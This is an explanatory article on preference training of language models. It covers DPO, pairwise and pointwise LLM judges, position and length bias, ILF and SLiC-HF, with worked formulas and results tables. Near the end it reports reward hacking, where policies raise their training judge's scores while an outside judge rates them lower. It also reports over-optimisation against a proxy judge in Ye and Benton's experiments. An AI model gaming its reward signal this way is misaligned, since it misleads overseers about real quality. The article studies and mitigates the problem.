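# Separate Pairwise Judges and Self-Judging Policies in Preference Training

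## How a language model judges pairs of responses for training

Preference training is a stage in which a language model, called the policy, learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which response is better. Training makes the policy more likely to produce responses like the better one and less likely to produce responses like the worse one. At first people gave the verdicts, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so since 2022 researchers have used language models for much of this work, sometimes a separate model and sometimes the policy itself.

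### Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and the reward model

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then adds stray dates and web metadata. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. Lambert points out that SFT trains the model to imitate text token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

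*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair.

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how verdicts arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden number, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two rewards:

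$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 0.8 gives about 0.69. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward has no natural zero, and comparisons within prompts don't determine how rewards compare across prompts.

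A reward model estimates these numbers. It is typically the SFT model with one extra output layer that gives each response, taken on its own, a single number called a pointwise score. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. A larger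 $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the SFT model.

### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF keeps several large models in play at once and is awkward to tune. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward model could drop out. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best solves the penalised problem is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. One can turn that equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy. The rescaling factor is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over all possible responses, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only ever needs the difference between two rewards for one prompt. The factor cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

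$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same meanings as above. The difference $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more probable response $y$ has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale.

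If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. The sigmoid gives 0.62, and the loss on this pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and reference were identical. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight in the gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

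The loss takes only a winning response and a losing one, so it doesn't depend on how clear the win was or which judge picked the winner.

### Reading a verdict from one token

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put an off-the-shelf language model in the labeller's place. Their prompt opens with instructions, optionally adds a few worked examples, then gives the text and the two candidates, and breaks off at the point where the verdict should come. A stripped-down template looks like this:

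```
Which of the two summaries is better? Answer A or B.
Text: {text}
Summary A: {first summary}
Summary B: {second summary}
Better summary:
```

A model in this role is a generative judge because it writes its verdict as ordinary text, without an added output layer. It is also a pairwise judge because its prompt contains both responses.

At every position, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so we can read a judge's preference before it writes an answer. We look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one, which gives the choice-token probability of each response. If "A" has 0.56, "B" has 0.24 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the first summary gets $0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70$. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used the tokens "1" and "2" in the same way. Some judges need training first. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues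 (2023) fine-tuned a model on human preference pairs with the correct letter as the target.

The probability carries more information than the letter alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model on soft labels such as 0.6 against 0.4, and RSO (Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization), another method from 2023, turns the probability into a score. However, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* that a token's likelihood does not measure confidence unless it is calibrated, so a judge that gives 0.70 may not be right seven times in ten.

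*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the judge's probability as a proxy for the probability that a person would prefer the first response. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Google's PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 69 to 73 percent of pairs in tests of summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues used the same model to label training data, human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two policies tied in a direct comparison. So a judge can disagree with people on more than a quarter of pairs and still produce labels that train a policy about as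 well as human labels do, at least on tasks of this kind. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that the machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

A reward model scores one response at a time, and two responses can then be compared by subtracting their scores. These scores always rank a set of responses consistently, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls, while a knockout tournament, as in SLiC-HF, takes seven.

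Language models can give pointwise scores as text, too. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also had a model rate single responses from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer "Good" or "Bad" and used the probability of "Good" as the score.

In two tests, judges that compared two responses were more accurate than judges that scored each response separately, but by less than two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model each way on the same summarisation data. The pairwise version matched human verdicts on 73.23 percent of held-out pairs and the pointwise version on 71.34 percent. They had expected the pairwise version to do better because the human raters had also compared responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness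 in dialogue and got 66.49 percent for pairwise and 66.11 percent for pointwise. The greater attraction of the pairwise format is probably that DPO needs only the order of the two responses, and a judge can be prompted for that without a defined scale.

### Position bias and length bias

A pairwise judge's verdict may depend on which response comes first in the prompt. This error, known as position bias, cannot occur with a reward model.

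Suppose a judge gives response $y_1$ a probability of 0.70 of being the better response when $y_1$ comes first, but 0.55 when $y_1$ comes second and the token "B" refers to it. A judge unaffected by order would give the same probability both times. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which gives $(0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625$. Response $y_1$ still wins, but by less than the first order suggested. If the second probability had been 0.40, the two orders would have disagreed about the winner. The average would have been 0.55, which is close to a tie, but DPO would still count the pair as a full win for $y_1$.

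Judging a pair in only one order cannot reveal position bias, because any split between preference and position would fit the single result. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for $y_1$ divided by the probability against it. It treats each verdict as a preference term plus a position term that changes sign when the responses trade places. In the example, the log-odds for the two orders are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.52, is the preference, and half their difference, 0.32, is the bias toward the first slot. The preference converts to a probability of 0.63, almost the same as the plain average of the two probabilities. The calculation assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair.

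The bias can be large. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the researchers showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the judge's preference 76.2 percent of the time for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4 percent for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. All three are small models, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues also found the effect most prevalent in their smaller judges. But size doesn't fully explain the bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. A difference of four questions is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the bias depending at least as much on the judge as on the prompt.

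*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. This is a particular problem for preference training, because two responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are often close. The methods of Guo, Zhang and colleagues and of Lee, Kim and colleagues both average over the two orders, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

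Length bias is the tendency of a judge to favour longer responses whatever their quality, and swapping the order does nothing about it.

### Who wrote the responses, and when the verdict comes

Papers often confuse which model wrote the responses with when the judge compares them. Training is on-policy when the current policy wrote the responses, and off-policy when another model or an earlier version of the policy did. Feedback is online when the judge gives it during training on newly sampled responses, and offline when it was collected beforehand.

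DPO on a downloaded dataset is off-policy with offline feedback. The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is on-policy with online feedback, since the policy writes fresh responses and the reward model scores them immediately. Training can also be off-policy with online feedback. For example, a team might sample ten thousand pairs from the current policy, have a judge label them immediately, and then train on that batch for many steps. After the first update, the training is off-policy because the responses came from an earlier version of the policy. On-policy training with offline feedback is rare, because a judge cannot label responses before the policy writes them.

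Off-policy text can be quite improbable under the policy. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to responses from PaLM 2 S than to its own. Reward models have a related problem, because they give online feedback during RLHF but were trained on comparisons of older responses. As the policy moves away from those responses, the scores become what Lee, Phatale and colleagues call stale.

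Researchers use terms such as "on-policy" and "offline" differently, so a reader has to check each paper's definitions. Guo and colleagues list RSO as on-policy with online feedback, while Lee, Kim and colleagues class it as off-policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts it among the offline methods.

Judges also differ in whose weights produce the verdict. A separate judge uses neither the policy's current weights nor those of an earlier copy, as when PaLM 2 L judges responses from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. In a self-judging policy, the model that writes the responses also compares them. The judging copy may change with every update or stay frozen at an earlier state.

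## Choosing the rewrite that follows human feedback: ILF, March 2023

A preference pair records which response won but not why. In Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), a person writes down what is wrong with a response, and a language model generates several rewrites to fix it. A language-model judge then picks the rewrite that best follows the feedback, and that rewrite becomes a training example. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They objected that each ordinary comparison carries little information, and *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an Alignment Forum post about the work, uses the term "low-resolution".

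### From a first summary to a training example

The experiments used two models from OpenAI: GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and FeedME, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. For each Reddit post the procedure ran as follows:

1. FeedME wrote a first summary.
2. A person wrote feedback on its most important shortcoming.
3. FeedME read the post, the summary and the feedback, and wrote five new summaries.
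4. FeedME judged each of the five, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score.
5. GPT-3 learned, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to produce that summary from the post alone.

The policy here is GPT-3, which was fine-tuned without the feedback or the first summary in its input, so it needs no feedback after training. FeedME wrote the first summaries, rewrote them using the feedback, and judged the rewrites. GPT-3 was used as the policy because OpenAI's API did not let customers fine-tune FeedME. The judge therefore had different weights from the policy, but it scored its own rewrites. In the general form of ILF, the policy also writes the first responses, and each new round starts from the fine-tuned policy's outputs. The main experiments ran only one round.

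Thirty-one annotators worked on the data, which included 5,000 training posts. For each post, they chose the better of two summaries, wrote feedback on a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. On average, a comparison took them 62 seconds, feedback 183 seconds and an ideal summary 196 seconds. Written feedback therefore took about three times as long as a comparison and only 13 seconds less than an ideal summary. For short summaries, at least, the case for ILF has to rest on better training rather than on saving annotators' time.

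The method also needs a model that can act on feedback. To test this, Scheurer and colleagues built sentences containing up to ten offensive words, told models of several sizes to remove up to three specific words, and counted how often the output matched the target exactly.

| Model size | GPT-3 | FeedME |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (Ada) | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
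| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Only the largest models managed it with any regularity, so the summarisation experiments used only the 175-billion-parameter models. Even the largest models failed more than 60 percent of the time, and instruction tuning made little difference.

### Why only the best rewrite remains

Fine-tuning on the best of five rewrites looks like a rule of thumb, but Scheurer and colleagues derive it from a probabilistic objective. Let $c$ be the post, $x_1$ a summary and $R$ a reward that measures the summary's quality. The derivation starts from a target distribution in which better summaries are more probable:

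$$p^*_c(x_1) \propto e^{\beta R(x_1 \mid c)}$$

In this formula $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a large $\beta$ (a low temperature) concentrates the probability on the best summaries. DPO divides the reward by $\beta$, so a large value has the opposite effect.

Training should bring the policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the target. Minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p^*_c$ to the policy comes to the same thing as minimising

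$$-\sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1)\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)$$

which is supervised learning on samples from $p^*_c$. Unfortunately there is no practical way to draw those samples. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from some other distribution $q_c$ and giving each sample the weight $p^*_c(x_1)/q_c(x_1)$, which corrects for having drawn from the wrong place. The estimate is less noisy the closer $q_c$ is to the target. In ILF, $q_c$ is the whole procedure of first summary, feedback and rewrite, and the feedback is there to pull the samples towards good summaries.

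The weights are still out of reach, because computing $q_c(x_1)$ would mean summing over every first summary and every piece of feedback that could have led to $x_1$. Scheurer and colleagues assume that $q_c$ is the same for all the rewrites. The weight then depends only on the reward, and rescaling the $N$ weights to sum to one gives

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta R_j}}$$

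Suppose the five rewrites have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ the best one gets a weight of 0.24, just above an equal share of 0.2. With $\beta = 10$ it gets 0.64, and with $\beta = 100$ it gets 0.99995. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the other four weights go to zero, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on the rewrite the judge scores highest, however small its lead.

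The assumption about $q_c$ is strong. Scheurer and colleagues justify it by the high quality of human feedback, but a language model can give very different probabilities to two rewrites that follow the same feedback equally well. The limit of infinite $\beta$ is also hard to reconcile with their claim that ILF yields a diverse range of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a single best policy. In that limit, the target puts all its probability on the top-scoring summary, so any diversity must come from elsewhere, such as the small number of rewrites per post.

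### A Yes/No question about each rewrite

In place of the unknown reward, the experiments used FeedME's answer to a question. Cut down to essentials, the prompt looks like this:

```
Post: {title and text}
First summary: {summary}
Feedback on it: {feedback}
Rewritten summary: {rewrite}
Does the rewritten summary follow the feedback? Yes or No:
```

The score is the probability of "Yes", rescaled in the same way as a choice-token probability:

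$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, a co-author who had not yet worked on the project wrote five prompts, two of which ask for "True" or "False" instead. Scheurer and colleagues average the scores from all five and call this judge the InstructRM Ensemble. It takes 25 calls to choose among five rewrites.

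Lee, Kim and colleagues class ILF's judge as pairwise, along with those of SLiC-HF, RSO and OAIF. The label fits loosely. Each prompt contains two summaries of the same post, but one is always the first summary, so the judge never compares two rewrites directly. It gives each rewrite a number, much like a pointwise score with the first summary and the feedback as context, rather than deciding which text is better overall. RSO later also scores responses against a baseline. ILF's arrangement has two practical advantages. The ranking is always consistent, as with other pointwise scores, and a constant lean towards "Yes" on any one prompt raises all five scores without reordering them, because the first summary and the rewrite keep their places in the prompt.

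A rewrite can follow the feedback and still be a poor summary, for example if it adds the missing detail but garbles the rest. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) is a journal paper that merges this work with a companion study on code. It defines the reward as the probability that the rewrite is a high-quality summary, then substitutes the probability of "Yes" for it. The paper supports part of this step with an independence assumption. As printed, that assumption would make a summary's quality independent of its own text once the first summary and the feedback are known, which is presumably unintended. Whether the substitution works is an empirical question in any case.

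### How well the judge chose

Scheurer and colleagues had people rank the rewrites of 200 posts. They then counted how often the rewrite that a method selected beat one picked at random, with ties counting as half a win, so a method no better than random selection would score 50 percent.

| How the rewrite was chosen | Wins against a random rewrite |
|---|---|
| Longest rewrite | 65.0% ± 2.7 |
| OPT-13B, trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3% ± 2.7 |
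| GPT-3 175B, trained on the same comparisons | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
| InstructRM Ensemble | 56.0% ± 3.0 |
| Embedding similarity to the feedback | 48.3% ± 3.0 |

The judge was better than chance, but only by two standard errors, and choosing the longest rewrite beat it by nine points. Single prompts scored between 50.0 and 58.0 percent, so averaging protected against a bad prompt but did not improve on the best one. Scheurer and colleagues describe the ensemble as the best performer, which is true only if one excludes the length rule, the trained models and two of the single prompts. Embedding similarity, which picks the rewrite whose numerical representation is closest to that of the feedback, had worked in their earlier study, where the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the ideal text should contain.

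Choosing longer rewrites probably did well because 77 percent of the feedback in the training data concerned missing content, and a longer rewrite had more room for it. The first summaries averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' ideal ones averaged 41. The same rule would fail on feedback that asked for cuts. The people doing the ranking may also have been biased toward longer summaries, and the test can't separate that bias from a real difference in quality.

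A second human evaluation, on 500 other posts, measured what selection added to the finished summaries.

| Summary | Beats the first summary | Fixes the most important fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewrite with feedback, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with feedback, picked by the judge | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary written from scratch | 83.2% | 74.0% |

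Telling FeedME to improve its summary, without giving it feedback, produced about half of the total gain over an even split. The feedback added 4.5 points and the judge another 5.2, so a weak judge improved quality about as much as feedback that took a person three minutes to write. Some of the judge's contribution may have come from favoring longer rewrites, since this evaluation did not test the rule of choosing the longest one.

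### What training on the rewrites achieved

After fine-tuning on 5,000 chosen rewrites, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to the human ones 31.3 percent of the time on 698 test posts. The rate was 28.9 percent after fine-tuning on the human summaries and 27.3 percent after fine-tuning on FeedME's first summaries. FeedME with no further training scored 22.5 percent.

ILF also beat human summaries with 100 and 1,000 training examples, and Scheurer and colleagues present this as a win. But the standard errors at 5,000 examples are 1.7 points each, so a gap of 2.4 points could easily be noise. In a second evaluation of the same two models, the figures were 36.0 and 35.4 percent, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie is odd, because the human summaries were clearly better texts. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn from, and GPT-3 did assign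 them higher probability before any training. With only 100 examples, however, ILF scored 19.6 percent, below untrained FeedME.

The best result came from adding a reward model. Scheurer and colleagues trained OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons. They asked it whether each summary, shown alone, was excellent, and trained it to answer "Yes" for the preferred summary and "No" for the other. The probability of "Yes" served as a pointwise score. This version agreed with people on 73.4 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 72.6 percent when the same model saw both summaries and answered "A" or "B". The small advantage that Zhao and colleagues found for the pairwise format did not appear here.

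The ILF policy then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen summary to the human one 50.8 percent of the time (± 1.9). The claim of human-level summarisation rests on this result. In the same evaluation, the ILF policy alone reached 36.0 percent, and FeedME without ILF training reached 45.1 percent when the same reward model chose from 64 samples. Most of the gain towards parity with human summaries therefore came from the comparisons, through selection at the time of use, which requires generating 64 summaries for every one delivered.

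Further rounds of feedback gave mixed results. A model trained on two rounds of 100 examples each had a win rate of 53.2 percent against a model that had continued training on first-round examples. Against models trained from scratch on the same number of first-round examples, the win rate was 49.4 percent after two rounds and 50.9 percent after three. Training from scratch on all 300 examples from the three rounds did better, at 55.6 percent, so the later rewrites may have been useful even though training on them in sequence was not a good way to use them.

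### Unit tests in place of a judge

Code allows an exact check on whether a rewrite works. The companion study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), used simple Python problems that CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, had failed to solve in 30 attempts. People explained what was wrong with one failed program per problem. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to apply such explanations, rewrote the programs, and unit tests were used instead of the judge to select which rewrites to keep.

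This left 78 training examples. The trained model solved 36 percent of the test problems on a single attempt, up from 26 percent before training. Training on people's own repairs gave 33 percent, and training on the reference solutions supplied with the problems gave 22 percent, worse than no training. As with the summaries, the rewrites were more predictable to the model than the reference solutions, and Chen and colleagues think this made them easier to learn from. There were only 100 test problems, so the three-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence that the rewrites are better training data.

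They also tried replacing the people with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. When it wrote both the feedback and the rewrites, the trained policy solved only 19 or 25 percent, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Of 50 sampled pieces of its feedback, 14 percent identified nothing to fix in a program that had failed its tests. Because the comparison changed both the feedback and the rewriter, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the feedback.

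### Using written feedback to correct the judge

In ILF, written feedback improves the responses that the policy imitates. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead used it to improve the judge, which then supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. They started from the premise that expert attention is scarce, because an expert may be able to assess a few thousand outputs well, while training uses far more.

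In the first of two experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. In both, the proxy judge started as the same model as the policy and scored outputs one at a time during training. Training against the proxy helped at first but then led to over-optimisation, where the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. The remedy was to collect new written assessments from the expert on the policy's latest outputs, update the proxy with them, and continue training.

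Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

| How the proxy judge learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
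| Grading rubrics in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

To make the rubrics, the expert model read about ten outputs along with its own assessments and the proxy's. The rubrics helped the weaker Qwen judge considerably but didn't help Haiku, which did slightly better with the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning the proxy judge on the expert's assessments worked in both settings. Each method had only one or two runs, and the expert model supplied both the feedback and the final measure of success. A score of 100 percent therefore means that Claude Opus rated the policy as highly as it would have rated a directly trained one, which is weak evidence of how a human expert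 would rate the stories or the plans.

Ye and Benton's comparison closest to ILF's original argument was between numerical scores and written comments as feedback for the proxy judge. With as many expert assessments as in the largest story run, they trained the judge on the scores alone, and over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update. With a smaller budget, they showed the judge the expert's comments without the scores and trained it on the gradings it then produced. The policy recovered about 80 percent of the possible improvement, as much as when the judge also had the scores.

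## Ranking a fixed set of samples by tournament: SLiC-HF, May 2023

ILF trains the policy on the best of five rewrites and discards the other four. SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) also starts from several responses to one prompt, but the policy learns from the losing responses as well. Zhao and colleagues proposed two variants. In sample-and-rank, the SFT model writes eight responses to each prompt, a trained judge ranks them once, and the policy trains on the resulting preference pairs. In direct training, the policy trains on pairs that people have already labelled, without a judge.

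The calibration part of SLiC-HF comes from an earlier paper by Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022). They noted that fine-tuned models often fail to give their better outputs a higher probability, since most training sets contain only one target text per prompt. They sampled several outputs from the model, ranked them by similarity to the human-written target, and trained the model to order its probabilities the same way. They computed similarity from the model's own internal representations of the two texts. SLiC-HF replaced this score with human preference, which a separate judge learns to predict. The ranking no longer requires a reference text, and the policy can become better than the references.

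### How the tournament produces pairs

The experiments used Reddit posts and about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Both came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train OpenAI models. The policy in SLiC-HF was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. The judge was T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, because smaller judges did not train reliably.

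The judge's training examples put the preferred summary in either position, which should discourage position bias. During ranking, however, the judge compares each pair in only one order, so any remaining bias goes undetected.

The eight summaries of a post enter a knockout tournament. Four matches leave four summaries, two more leave two, and a final decides the winner. Each match eliminates one summary, so $m$ candidates need $m-1$ comparisons, and each comparison yields one preference pair. With eight candidates that makes seven pairs:

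| Summary | Times preferred | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 3 | 0 |
| Losing finalist | 2 | 1 |
| Each losing semi-finalist | 1 | 1 |
| Each first-round loser | 0 | 1 |

The winner is the preferred response in three of the seven pairs, so it has more influence on the policy than any other summary. But a knockout is only good at finding the winner. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out that the result depends on seeding, which determines who meets whom. Even with a perfect judge and a random bracket, the second-best of eight summaries meets and loses to the best before the final three times in seven. Real judges also make mistakes. If a judge were right 73 percent of the time in every match, independently, the best summary would win all three of its matches only 39 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because some matches are easier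 than others, but it shows that the winner may not be the best of the eight.

Comparing all 28 pairs would give a fuller ranking. In *LiPO* (2024), a later paper by much of the same team, Liu, Qin and colleagues did this and scored each response by its average probability of winning. Most of the loss functions they tried worked better when they trained on more than two responses per prompt. Later work, such as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), has studied which pairs to compare and how often. Knockouts are still used where only the winner matters, as in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which uses one to pick the best of many responses.

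In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced RSO, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tournament's later rounds help. With eight samples per post, they used DPO's loss to train one policy on the four first-round pairs and another on all seven pairs. The extra pairs raised the win rate over reference summaries from 88.63 to 90.69 percent according to the judge that had ranked the pairs, but only from 68.51 to 68.57 percent according to PaLM 2-L, which had no part in training. The later rounds therefore seem mostly to have raised the policy's score with its own judge. With 64 samples per post, however, the full tournament raised the PaLM 2-L win rate by 2.2 points.

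### The hinge loss

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and trains on the pairs with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ exceeds that of the rejected response $y_l$ by the margin $\delta$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. If the preferred summary has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −39.5, the loss is $1 + 40 - 39.5 = 1.5$. If training moves them to −39 and −41, the sum is $1 + 39 - 41 = -1$, so the loss is 0 and this term stops changing the policy for that pair. DPO's loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

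In 2022, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared this simple loss with three others, one of which required a wider margin when the two outputs differed more in quality. The simple loss did best, improving the average overlap with reference texts by 4.27 percent, compared with about 3.5 percent for the others.

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a regulariser. It is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a target $y_{\text{ref}}$, which is either the human-written summary or the best of the eight samples. It keeps the policy near the SFT model, much like the Kullback-Leibler penalty in RLHF, but doesn't require a second copy of the weights in memory. The regulariser is useful because the hinge term depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Values of −60 and −62 would also give a loss of zero, even though the preferred summary would be far less likely than at −40.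 *SLIME* (2026) warns that losses of this kind can damage a model's fluency.

In experiments the regulariser has made little difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 500, and PaLM 2-L's win rates stayed between 67.3 and 67.9 percent. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar test with DPO. Adding fine-tuning on the preferred response raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3 to 26.1 percent and left the uncontrolled win rate at 21.9 percent.

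The missing reference model probably matters more. DPO compares how far each response's log-probability has moved since training began, while SLiC-HF compares the log-probabilities themselves. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it is usually lower for longer responses. When the preferred summary is the shorter one, the policy may already meet the margin, and the pair then adds nothing to the loss, but when it is the longer one, the loss is large. The loss could therefore favour longer summaries even if the judge has no length bias.

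Liu, Zhao and colleagues later measured each log-probability relative to the SFT model, which turns the loss into the support-vector-machine counterpart of DPO. For sampled summaries, the win rate fell by two points according to the training judge but rose from 67.34 to 68.46 percent according to PaLM 2-L, an outside judge. In dialogue, the win rate according to PaLM 2-L rose from 30.66 to 35.96 percent. They described the original loss as showing reward hacking on the summaries, because it scored higher than the new loss with the training judge and lower with PaLM 2-L.

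The name now refers to both versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the formula with a reference model "the SLiC-HF loss" and shows how to select it as the hinge option of the DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source training library. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists SLiC as a baseline with the two original settings, $\delta$ and $\lambda$. A result for "SLiC" in a recent paper may therefore come from either loss.

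### Pairwise and pointwise judges compared

The pairwise judge was 73.23 percent accurate, about two points better than the pointwise "Good" or "Bad" judge at 71.34 percent. Neither had much room to improve, since Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons and with the hired labellers on 77 percent.

To see whether the difference carried over to the policy, Zhao and colleagues trained policies with each judge and measured how often their summaries beat the human-written references:

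| Policy | Average words | Win rate over references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| Fine-tuned further on summaries that people preferred | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuned further on the best of eight, pointwise judge | 27.69 | 63.24% |
| Fine-tuned further on the best of eight, pairwise judge | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct training | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, pointwise judge | 38.44 | 82.42% |
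| SLiC-HF, pairwise judge | 37.96 | 86.21% |

(The SLiC-HF rows are the runs that used human-written summaries as the regulariser's target. Using the best sample instead changed the results by about one point.)

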